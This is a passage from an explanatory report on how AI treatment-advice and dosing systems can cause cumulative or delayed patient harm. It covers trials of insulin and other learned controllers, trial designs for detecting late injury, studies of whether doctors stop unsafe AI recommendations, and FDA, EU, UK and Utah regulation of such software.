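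An assistant could answer every standalone test question correctly and still be unable to manage a course of treatment. Each question supplies the relevant history, and the model's answer does not affect the next question. Google's 2025 study of AMIE, a conversational medical model, came closer to real care. Actors played patients over several visits in 100 scenarios, and specialists judged AMIE's management plans to be no worse overall than those of 21 primary care doctors. But the actors did not take the drugs, so the specialists could identify slow-developing injuries only by predicting them from the written plans.

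A test for cumulative and delayed harm could use scripted cases from the harm table:

- A patient starts diltiazem at the first visit and has swollen ankles at the second. The assistant should consider the drug as the cause before suggesting furosemide.
- A patient on a raised dose of warfarin finishes rifampicin. The assistant should arrange extra clotting tests for the following weeks.
- A patient stops fluoxetine and asks two weeks later about a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. The assistant should ask about recent antidepressants and advise waiting.
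- A letter from another hospital records earlier doses of doxorubicin. The assistant should count them towards the lifetime ceiling.

Testers should score the whole course of treatment as well as each answer. An assistant that is right 95% of the time at each of five visits completes only 77% of courses without an error, if its errors are independent. Testers should also ask the last question in each case twice, once with the full history and once in a new conversation. The assistant fails if it identifies the danger only when given the history and does not ask for the history when it is missing.

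## Testing in real patients and relying on clinicians' review

Few of the systems that learn treatment policies from past records ever advise on real patients. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. In 45 of them, the researchers tested their system only on past data, and in two they used a simulator. Only three studies included a prospective trial in people, and only one of those systems chose the dose of a drug.

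### The trials so far

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to build RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses. One model predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin. A second model learns which doses to recommend by testing them on the first, with a penalty for straying from what doctors prescribed.

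Sixteen patients then received insulin on the system's advice for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of the recommendations. Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar.

The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the system did better than a doctor would have. To calculate how many patients to enrol, the team assumed that doctors' own adjustments would lower blood sugar by 2.5 mmol per litre, exactly the fall it later observed. None of the sixteen patients had a severe episode, but with so few patients, the true risk could still be as high as 17%.

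RL-DITR's reward gives little weight to events more than a day or two away. The system takes seven steps a day with a discount factor of 0.9, so an event one day away keeps 48% of its weight and an event five days away keeps 2.5%. Every blood sugar reading below 3.9 mmol per litre gets the same penalty, whether the patient is slightly shaky or close to a coma.

A team with many of the same members ran a randomised trial of iNCDSS, software that recommends insulin doses. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 hospital patients to five days of insulin doses based on either the software's advice or the decisions of senior diabetes doctors. The team aimed to show that the software was not much worse than the doctors, meaning that its patients spent at most 6 percentage points less time with their blood sugar in the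 target range. They spent 2.7 points more time in that range (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0), so the software met this standard.

This is the best evidence so far that such a system can dose a drug competently, but it covers a narrow situation. The trial excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, even though insulin lasts longer when the kidneys are failing. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but with only 75 patients in the software group, the risk could still be as high as about 4%. Five days is far too short to detect damage to the eyes or kidneys.

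The other two trials in Frost's count did not involve drugs. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023), a learned controller set the strength of an implanted brain stimulator every two seconds. The controller's state covered only the last 20 seconds of brain signals, so it could not respond to effects that build up over hours. The learned controllers ran for about 15 hours in total across four patients.

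Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested a program that adjusts exercises and drinking habits for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The trial lasted three months, longer than any of the others, but the symptoms typically last 3 to 12 months, so some of the men would probably have improved without the program.

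| System | Patients | Time under the system | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-DITR (insulin) | 16 | Up to 5 days | Patients' own first day | Average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre |
| iNCDSS (insulin) | 149, half of them on the system | 5 days | Senior doctors | Time in range 76.4%, against 73.6% |
| Brain stimulation | 4 | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes | Constant stimulation | 20% to 55% less energy, with mostly similar symptoms |
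| Incontinence training | 16 | 3 months | Patients' own starting point | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

More trials of insulin software exist, but many test a different kind of product. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, covers products ranging from advice tools to pumps that adjust insulin automatically. A good result for an automatic pump is weak evidence for a policy learned from hospital records.

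In intensive care trials, the systems that reduced deaths gave warnings rather than treatment advice. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Five of the trials tested AI. In eight of the ten, the system improved some measure of care, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was deteriorating. In two, the system reduced deaths. One of these trials tested a model that predicts sepsis, and the other tested an early-warning system.

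Munoz and colleagues also found that trial reports often omitted the version of the algorithm that the hospital had used. If developers update the software every few months, an injury that appears after a year was caused by a version that may no longer exist, and only a dated record of versions can link the injury to that version.

### What randomised trials of fluids found

Two recent studies show what a trial can reveal about choosing between fluid and vasopressors, a choice that AI systems for sepsis also have to make. Neither study tested an AI system.

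Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) ran the ARISE FLUIDS trial at 51 sites in three countries. They enrolled 1,000 emergency patients whose blood pressure was still low after at least a litre of fluid. They assigned half to start vasopressors at once with little further fluid, and half to receive more fluid first and vasopressors later. The assigned treatment lasted between 6 and 24 hours.

| | Early vasopressors | More fluid |
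|---|---|---|
| Median fluid in the first 24 hours | 1,140 ml | 2,248 ml |
| Patients given a vasopressor in that time | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The main outcome was the same in both groups, with a confidence interval of 2.7 days either way, but the extra fluid led to about one more case of pulmonary oedema for every 23 patients. The investigators could report this because they had listed pulmonary oedema as a safety outcome beforehand. Doctors knew which treatment each patient was having, which may have affected how readily they diagnosed oedema, but the difference is large.

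The AI Clinician also recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and its developers' estimates implied that at least half of the deaths were avoidable. ARISE FLUIDS moved treatment in the same direction for everyone in one group and found no gain in days alive and out of hospital. A policy that chose well for each patient might still do better, since some patients can benefit and others be harmed even when the average shows no difference. But the result makes it harder to believe that the benefit would be as large as the AI Clinician's developers estimated.

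The trial's scoring is also worth copying. A patient who died before day 90 scored 0, however long they had survived, so the score gave no credit for the days before a late death. The reward in the OVISS vasopressin study did give credit for those days. Because a patient who spent all 90 days in hospital would also score 0, the team repeated the analysis with deaths scored at −1.

The second study followed patients for longer. *Effects of an early restrictive versus liberal fluid strategy* (Jorda, Gelbenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports on SHAMROC, which tracked participants from CLOVERS, an earlier American trial comparing restricted and generous fluid. The two groups had similar memory and thinking, mobility, disability and quality of life at six months, and outcomes did not differ at 12 months either.

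SHAMROC is reassuring about large average effects, but it lost many participants to follow-up. It included 898 of the 1,563 CLOVERS participants. By the six-month assessment, 271 had died and 196 had been lost, which left 431 survivors to assess. The study therefore missed 31% of the people not known to have died, and patients with failing memories may be among the hardest to reach.

Deaths create a separate problem because memory can't be measured in patients who have died. If one treatment killed the frailest patients, its survivors would look healthier. Jorda and colleagues used a 50% trimmed mean, which ranks deaths as the worst results, discards the worse half of each group and averages the rest. With 271 deaths among 702 people, the discarded results also include those of about 80 survivors with the worst scores. A severe injury that affected only a few patients would hardly change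 the average, so a trial looking for such injuries should also count them directly.

### Designing a trial for late harm

A trial can assign each patient to the system or to usual care for the whole course of treatment, which compares the two approaches including any effects that build up over time. It can instead randomise each decision separately, with a computer choosing every four hours whether the patient gets the system's treatment or the doctor's. This produces a lot of data about immediate effects, since 100 patients with 18 decisions each provide 1,800 comparisons.

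Randomising each decision separately is a poor way to find cumulative harm, because hardly any patients get the full course of treatment that a hospital would be adopting. With even odds of following the system at each of 18 decisions, 97% of patients would get the treatment it recommends 5 to 13 times, and only one in 262,144 would get it every time. Sequential multiple assignment randomised trials (SMARTs), which randomise patients again at a few planned stages, fall between this design and one that randomises each patient only once.

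Randomising patients can also blur the comparison if the same doctors treat both groups, because they may start applying the system's habits to everyone. Randomising whole wards avoids this but requires more patients, since people on the same ward tend to have similar results. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 50 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial has to be about twice as large.

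The delay column of the harm table should determine the length of follow-up. A trial of a doxorubicin schedule could follow patients with heart scans for a year after the last dose, because 98% of the cases detected in the 2015 study showed up on scans within that time. Waiting for symptoms would take decades. Where a harm has no early sign, investigators can get patients' consent at the start to trace them later through hospital and death records.

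A trial that ends follow-up too soon needs more patients to detect a delayed harm. For example, if a policy doubles the risk of a late injury from 2% to 4%, a trial needs about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If follow-up ends when only half of the injuries have appeared, the comparison is between 1% and 2%, and the trial needs about 2,300 in each group. If a third of the patients also drop out, it has to enrol nearly 3,500 in each group.

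Investigators also need to record any treatment given before enrolment and the treatment each patient then received, which may differ from what the system recommended. In the ARISE FLUIDS trial, investigators counted fluid given before patients reached hospital, plotted the running total for 24 hours after randomisation and tracked fluid balance for a week. These totals help explain a difference between the randomised groups, but they should not replace the comparison between those groups. Sicker patients usually receive higher doses, so comparing high-dose with low-dose patients reintroduces the confounding that randomisation removed.

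A trial needs stopping rules at two levels. For each patient, it can set a total dose or a test result at which treatment by the system ends. For the whole trial, an independent committee reviews the results at planned points and can halt the trial. ARISE FLUIDS had one such review, based on the main outcome in the first 500 patients.

For delayed harm, the timing of these reviews should depend on how many patients have been followed for long enough. If a trial enrols 50 patients a month and the injury takes six months to appear, only 200 of the first 500 patients will have reached six months when the 500th joins. A committee meeting then would mostly see patients in whom the injury had not had time to appear. Repeated reviews also raise the chance of a false alarm, so each review needs a stricter threshold than the usual 5%. With five equally spaced reviews at the 5% threshold, there is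 a 14% chance that a harmless policy will appear to differ from usual care.

Finally, investigators must keep following patients who stop the treatment or switch to another. In the invented trial below, the system's policy damages some patients' hearts, and early side effects lead many of those patients to stop treatment.

| Group | Patients | Later heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| System's policy, continued | 400 | 8 (2%) |
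| System's policy, stopped early | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| System's policy, everyone | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |
| Usual care | 500 | 10 (2%) |

Researchers who analyzed only the patients who completed treatment would find a 2% risk in both groups and conclude that the policy was safe. Intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group to which they were assigned, shows nearly three times the risk. It works only if someone is still collecting data on the 100 people who stopped.

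### Do doctors stop unsafe advice?

Developers often respond to safety concerns by pointing out that a doctor approves every recommendation. In the iNCDSS trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations. Most of these were probably good, but we can't tell from the adoption rate whether the doctors would have noticed a bad dose, because the trial didn't test them with deliberately wrong ones.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London tested how doctors respond when some recommendations are deliberately unsafe. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then displayed a recommendation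 that the team had written to look like AI advice, and the doctor could revise the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which doctors would not stop the recommendation and only asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error if one was available.

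In 38 cases, the nurse followed a script to try to change the doctor's decision about an unsafe recommendation. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted recommendations they had been about to stop.

Doctors on real wards would probably stop dangerous advice less often. In the study, they had no time pressure, a third of the advice they saw was dangerous, and someone asked them each time whether to stop it. The doses were also deliberately extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have inflated the stopping rate.

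Even if doctors stop 83% of unsafe recommendations, patients have limited protection over a long course of treatment. If a system makes five unsafe recommendations and each has an independent 83% chance of being stopped, at least one gets through 61% of the time. False alarms are another problem. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would stop about 17 of those and 284 safe ones, so only about one stop in 18 would prevent a dangerous dose. Doctors who learned this from experience might well stop fewer recommendations.

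Explanations did not obviously help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from the recommendation itself rather than the four explanations beside it, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how much they looked at it.

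The 2025 paper also found that doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. This finding matters more for cumulative harm, because in most hospitals a running total would be in the chart. A designer who wants doctors to consider the total should therefore put it next to the recommendation.

Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 228 American critical care doctors each made six difficult decisions with help from a system that performs badly in complex cases. Those shown a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Doctors given a less directive form of advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time.

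The researchers suggest that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompts doctors to reconsider their own assessment. However, the 31.8% is the score for following the recommendations, not for doctors working without the system. Doctors who saw the simple recommendations still missed the best treatment in more than 40% of decisions.

### Approving every step and missing the total

In the Imperial experiment, each doctor made only one round of decisions per patient. Festor and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real care involves reassessing the same patient over time. Their 83% is therefore a rate for spotting a single bad dose, and it doesn't measure how often doctors would notice the tenth ordinary dose of doxorubicin or the third litre of fluid.

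There are good reasons to expect a lower rate. Reviewers tend to judge a dose against the one before it, so small changes look harmless. A doctor who accepts any increase of less than 20% will approve ten successive increases of 15%, which together quadruple the dose. Responsibility is also divided among doctors. Over three days, half a dozen of them may each correctly approve a few steps without any of them being asked whether the whole course is sensible.

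How well a doctor can review a recommendation depends heavily on what the system displays. In the case of the woman with septic shock, the system recommends a third litre of fluid at eight o'clock. The doctor on duty started work at six and may not know about the earlier litres unless the display shows them.

| | Display for a single step | Display for the whole course |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 1 litre of fluid | 1 litre of fluid, the third since noon |
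| Blood pressure | Low | Low again within four hours of each earlier litre |
| Total fluid | Not shown | 2 litres since noon and 3 if approved; amount before intensive care unknown |
| Signs of harm | Current oxygen level | Oxygen level and breathing rate since noon |
| Next step | Not shown | What the system expects to recommend at midnight |

The left-hand display makes approval look reasonable. The right-hand display shows the doctor that the treatment's effect has already worn off twice, which is a reason to try the vasopressor. The word "unknown" also matters, because a blank or a zero would suggest that the patient had received no fluid earlier.

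For other harms, the display should show the information in the last column of the harm table. For doxorubicin, it should also show how much of the lifetime allowance would remain.

Forecasts of the next few steps should come with their likely error. RL-DITR can plan a day of insulin in advance, but its predictions of blood sugar were off by an average of 2.1 to 2.3 mmol per litre in tests on past records. If it forecasts a level of 6, which is comfortably in range, the actual level could be 3.9, at the bottom edge of the range. A doctor shown only the forecast would have no reason to arrange an extra test.

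The timing of reviews can also be improved. Fan and colleagues' incontinence program requests a clinician's review when the model's confidence in its recommendation is low, the patient's behaviour varies a lot, or their other illnesses are complex. The clinician then sees the model's confidence and a summary of the patient's history. This uses clinicians' limited time sensibly, but a model's confidence can be very high for a tenth dose that resembles the previous nine. A system should therefore also request a review when the total dose passes a set fraction of its limit, and ask the clinician to approve the plan for the rest of the course as well as the next dose.

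A hospital can test whether its reviewers notice known harms before it relies on their approval. Festor and colleagues avoided repeated decisions because each choice would change the patient's later condition, multiplying the number of scenarios. A simpler experiment could start with a course of treatment already under way and show every doctor the same sixth or tenth recommendation. Half the doctors would see the single-step display and half the full one. Some of the courses should be safe, so researchers can also count how often the fuller display leads doctors to stop treatment the patient needs.

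## What regulators require of systems that advise repeatedly

American law exempts much treatment software from device regulation if a clinician can check the basis of each recommendation. The exemption therefore relies on clinicians, who can approve each recommendation and still miss the harm that builds up over the whole series. A developer has to find out whether the software counts as a medical device, if so what evidence the regulator requires, and whether any rule covers the sequence of advice as well as single recommendations.

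### When advice counts as a device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not binding, but it shows where FDA intends to focus its oversight.

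| Criterion | Exempt software | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring devices | Detecting low blood sugar from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Medical information | Displays, analyses or prints information relevant to a patient's care | Choosing drugs from a file of the patient's genetic variants |
| Recommendations | Supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient to take |
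| Independent review | Lets the professional check the basis of a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it | Sounding an alarm for sepsis |

Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt. If it does, the developer doesn't have to show FDA any evidence that it works.

Software that names one specific treatment still fails the recommendations criterion. But in 2026, FDA announced that it would not enforce the device rules where "only one option is clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. In one of FDA's examples, a program recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Where several treatments are reasonable, the software can offer a list, ranked or unranked.

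Whether only one option is appropriate can depend on what the patient has already received. Another 60 mg per square metre of doxorubicin would take a patient who has already had 540 over the most common lifetime limit, but a system that has only this month's blood tests might still recommend it as the obvious next step.

FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Software that supported time-critical decisions used to fail the recommendations criterion. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides from March, explains that the agency removed this test but still considers urgency under independent review, because a clinician in a hurry is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to check the software's reasoning. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore benefit from the new policy, while one that predicts trouble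 within 24 hours remains a device.

A system like the AI Clinician would almost certainly be a device, because it recommends specific doses every four hours for patients who may be in shock. Software for slower treatments can qualify for an exemption more easily. FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs, provided that the oncologist can see the studies behind the ranking and the warnings on the drugs' labels.

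The urgency test concerns how much time the doctor has to check the advice, not how serious an eventual injury could be. That makes sense for a single decision, but extra time is little help if the display leaves out the total dose. FDA's examples of potentially exempt software also include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. A doctor may have enough time to review each day's suggestions, but the example does not require the program to show how much fluid the patient has received that week.

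### Repeated measurements and repeated doses

FDA's guidance has a test for repeated measurements but none for repeated treatment, and it does not mention total exposure. FDA defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated" measurements of a signal, and software that analyses a pattern fails the inputs criterion. One laboratory glucose result is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern. Hourly oxygen and heart rate readings also count as a pattern in FDA's examples.

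This gives developers a reason to ignore trends that matter for dosing, such as a steady fall in kidney function. The incentive is limited, because FDA accepts a continuum between single and continuous measurements and allows daily blood chemistry in the fluid example.

Recording past treatment seems less likely to make software count as a device. FDA's examples of software it would exempt or leave alone include some that use previous antibiotics or cancer treatment history as inputs. Developers therefore have little regulatory reason to leave out a patient's lifetime dose.

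FDA's independent review criterion comes closest to requiring software to account for a patient's total lifetime dose. FDA recommends that software identify its inputs, tell the clinician when expected data are missing, and use inputs that "do not omit material information". For doxorubicin, the lifetime dose is plainly material. A hospital buying a system could cite this wording and ask the seller to show what the software does when another hospital's records are missing. FDA does not check exempt software before it goes on sale.

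Under the Cures Act, the government can later withdraw an exemption by order, after notice and a period for comment, if the software function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Someone would first have to connect the injuries to the software, which is hard when the injuries appear months apart in different hospitals.

### Insulin software

Once software counts as a device, the evidence FDA requires depends on the device's class. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest-risk class, which requires premarket approval. Its maker can ask FDA to move it to class II if requirements for that type, known as special controls, would make it reasonably safe and effective. Later products of the same type have to meet those controls and show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market.

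FDA has written special controls for two kinds of insulin software. *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) covers one of them, programs that use glucose readings to recommend changes to a patient's insulin. It followed an application for DreaMed Advisor Pro. The rule, 21 CFR 862.1358, requires "robust data" showing that the recommendations are clinically valid, and a plan to reduce dosing errors and limit the harm from any that remain. The software must not be intended for automated dosing.

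The most useful requirement for repeated advice is that the developer must state how long a period of data and how many readings the software needs to make an accurate recommendation. This makes it possible to tell whether the advice is based on an afternoon of data or a fortnight. However, the rule sets no limit on accumulated insulin and has no separate requirement for delayed effects.

FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates doses and orders a pump to deliver them. FDA first classified this type of software in 2019, for Tandem's Control-IQ. Under the rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, the maker must show that treatment stays safe when the connection to the pump or glucose sensor fails and when it returns. The controller must also log its commands and the confirmations it receives. Investigators can then add up the doses the pump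 confirmed, which may be fewer than those the software ordered.

This rule has no explicit cumulative limit either. It allows FDA to require data after release to "monitor for rare adverse events", but rare and late injuries need different studies. Following 10,000 people for a month could reveal an injury that strikes one in 1,000 within days, but would miss an injury that affects one in ten after a year.

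### Devices that adjust treatment automatically

The FDA addresses accumulation most directly in its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment in response. The guidance covers insulin systems, anaesthesia machines and pumps that adjust fluids or blood-pressure drugs as blood pressure changes.

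The FDA recommends that device makers consider limiting the total amount of drug delivered over time, including any that "the body has not yet responded to". This extends the insulin-on-board calculation to other drugs. Makers should also describe how the device follows the drug's label, including the maximum rate and cumulative amount it can deliver.

Several other recommendations apply to a whole course of treatment. Makers should study how long the body takes to respond, how that response changes as the disease progresses, and how other drugs alter it. They should also compare the timing of the device's decisions with the timing used in the studies its rules are based on. If an infusion was changed once an hour in a trial and the device changes it every five minutes, the device makes twelve times as many decisions, and the trial may not show whether they are safe.

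Automatic control can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a pump keeps mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg overnight by raising the vasopressor dose from 0.1 to 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. An alarm set for 60 mmHg never sounds, although the patient now needs four times as much drug. FDA therefore recommends showing the current and past amounts delivered, with alarms where necessary.

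If the device detects a fault, it should enter a fallback mode that lets staff take over safely. For example, a pump that loses its sensor might continue at a preset rate while it alerts the nurse and displays the amount already given. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt staff to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, so that those doses count toward its safety limits.

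| FDA document | Accumulated dose | Delayed effects | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support guidance, 2026 | No requirement | No requirement | Software should show missing inputs |
| Insulin adjustment rule, 2018 | No explicit limit; developer states how much glucose history is needed | No separate requirement | Plan to limit harm from dosing errors |
| Automated insulin rule, 2022 | No explicit limit; log of commands and confirmations | Data after release on rare harms, if FDA requires them | Safe treatment when communication fails |
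| Closed-loop guidance, 2023 | Consider limiting the total, including drug yet to act | Study delays and changes in response | Fallback modes and a safe handover to staff |

The closed-loop guidance is not binding and gives little specific advice on machine learning. FDA asks makers to describe the model, its training and the patients the data came from, but tells them to discuss the design and test plan with the agency. The guidance also does not cover systems that only advise, so it applies to a pump that gives a third litre of fluid by itself but not to a program that recommends the same litre to a doctor. Developers of advisory systems can and should still adopt its recommendations.

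### Software that changes during treatment

AI developers often want to retrain a model after release. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out how they can get permission in advance. The developer describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and the risks they could create. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that, for a device with premarket approval, a change that follows the plan needs no further application if the device remains safe and effective.

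Such a plan can prevent long delays in fixing a known fault, but it can also mean that one patient receives advice from several versions of a system. With an update every three months, a year of treatment would involve at least four versions. Each might perform well on patients who use it from the start, but nobody would have tested what happens when it takes over treatment that another version began.

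A developer can test the handover between versions by starting the new version partway through recorded courses of treatment, with the earlier doses intact. The update plan should treat a change to the reward, the horizon or the amount of history in the state as a change to the whole course of treatment. The fallback should be to return to the previous version, although this cannot remove the doses patients have already received.

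In January 2025, FDA also published broader draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reports that the head of FDA's device centre plans to issue a final version. FDA placed the guidance on the lower-priority B-list of its guidance agenda.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, covers software that its maker intends for treating or diagnosing individual patients. It has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa by default, class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device or its maker's quality system before the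 device is sold.

That wording doesn't require the injury to be immediate, so heart failure ten years after chemotherapy should count. However, the EU's official guidance on classifying software also considers how critical the patient's situation is, which makes urgency matter again. Two developers could therefore assign different classes to software that recommends a slow-acting drug.

The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk AI. This category includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a notified body's assessment.

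| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable risk | Analyse known and foreseeable hazards, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life |
| Human oversight | No general duty to have a person review each recommendation | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist over-reliance, override it and stop it |
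| Monitoring | Collect safety data after release and look for unknown side effects | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life |
| Records | Keep technical documents for at least ten years after the last device is sold | Keep automatic logs for a suitable period, at least six months |

Neither law limits accumulated dose or requires a test of the whole course of advice, but the duty to analyse foreseeable hazards is broad enough to cover both. Researchers published a dose curve for doxorubicin in 1979, so a company could hardly call heart failure from the tenth dose unforeseeable. The duty is harder to apply to late injuries that are not yet known, and for those the law depends on monitoring.

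The human oversight requirement could be a basis for requiring a display of the patient's whole course of treatment, because people cannot understand a system's limits if they do not know that it does not count fluid given in the emergency department. But a company might try to comply with an override button and a warning about over-reliance, neither of which would show the doctor that the recommended litre is the patient's third.

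Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. Eight doses of doxorubicin, given three weeks apart, take about five months, and heart scans in the 2015 study first showed damage a median of 3.5 months after the last dose. By then the log of the first recommendation would be more than eight months old. Hospitals usually keep prescription records for much longer, but these don't show what the software recommended or which inputs it had. The Act requires logs to be kept for a suitable period, which is a good argument for keeping them for years.

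The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for companies that make general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set a date of 2 August 2027 for them, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Developers should check the current consolidated text for the deadline and comply with the Medical Device Regulation in the meantime.

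### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older European law. Under these rules, much stand-alone decision software falls into class I, where the manufacturer itself declares that the product complies. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, and Great Britain also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark.

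Stronger monitoring rules took effect in Great Britain on 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to follow a surveillance plan throughout a device's lifetime and to act on what they find. This could help with late harm, but some harm may appear after the device is withdrawn. A company might withdraw a cancer-drug dosing program after three years, long before some patients develop heart failure from the treatment.

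The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators test ways to assess AI devices. In September 2025, the agency launched a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. Until new rules take effect, developers in Great Britain face no specific legal test for cumulative advice and must cover that risk in the general safety assessment.

### Utah's pilots

Utah lets AI do part of a prescriber's job. Bruce reports that the state already allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026, the state also allowed Nolla Health's AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that this pilot will last one year. ASCO AI in Oncology describes another new pilot, in which AI writes care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

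Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Acne is a sensible place to begin because little of a typical skin treatment enters the blood, and irritation usually appears within days or weeks. Slower problems are still possible, such as bacterial resistance if the list includes antibiotic creams and patients use them for months.

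The stages depend on the number of patients, not the length of follow-up, so late harm can be missed when patients sign up quickly, as it can in a trial. For example, if an injury takes 12 weeks to appear and the first 500 patients all join in less time than that, a physician who looks for it when the 500th patient joins will not find it.

| New patients a week | Week in which the 500th joins | Patients followed for 12 weeks by then | Risk that zero injuries would rule out (95% confidence) |
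|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 380 | Above 0.8% |
| 20 | 25 | 260 | Above 1.1% |
| 50 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 250 | 2 | 0 | None |

A safer rule would set a minimum for both the number of patients and the length of follow-up. Physicians could, for example, approve every prescription until 100 patients had completed six months of follow-up. With 50 new patients a week, that would take about 28 weeks instead of two.

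Renewals for chronic conditions are a larger concern because each one extends a treatment that may already have lasted years, during which the patient's kidney function may have declined. If reviewers check a random 5% of renewals, a patient with 12 renewals a year has a 46% chance of having at least one reviewed. A reviewer with time to check 60 renewals could instead read a full year of renewals and test results for five patients, and would be much more likely to notice a dose that is no longer right.

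Utah's permission also does not change federal device rules, because a state can change its own rules on who may prescribe but not the federal definition of a device. Under FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients instead of clinicians is a device, although FDA has separate policies of not enforcing the rules for some low-risk products.

### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of lighter regulation have a good argument for exempting software that gives a single recommendation. The Cures Act exempts software that provides "recommendations" but does not explicitly require more than one each time. A rule that favours lists encourages a company to add a poor second option to a good first one, which wastes the doctor's time and could lead to a worse choice. FDA's new policy removes that incentive when only one option is appropriate.

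Regulation can also delay tools that prevent cumulative harm. The lifetime dose table that Duke's staff built for anthracyclines is useful and easy to check, but a hospital might never build one if it required device review. Existing care is a poor standard to protect because the usual order-entry test does not cover total dose. Suppose a dosing tool would prevent five serious injuries for every 1,000 patients and cause one. If it were used for 2,000 patients a year, a two-year delay would result in 16 more serious injuries than releasing it immediately.

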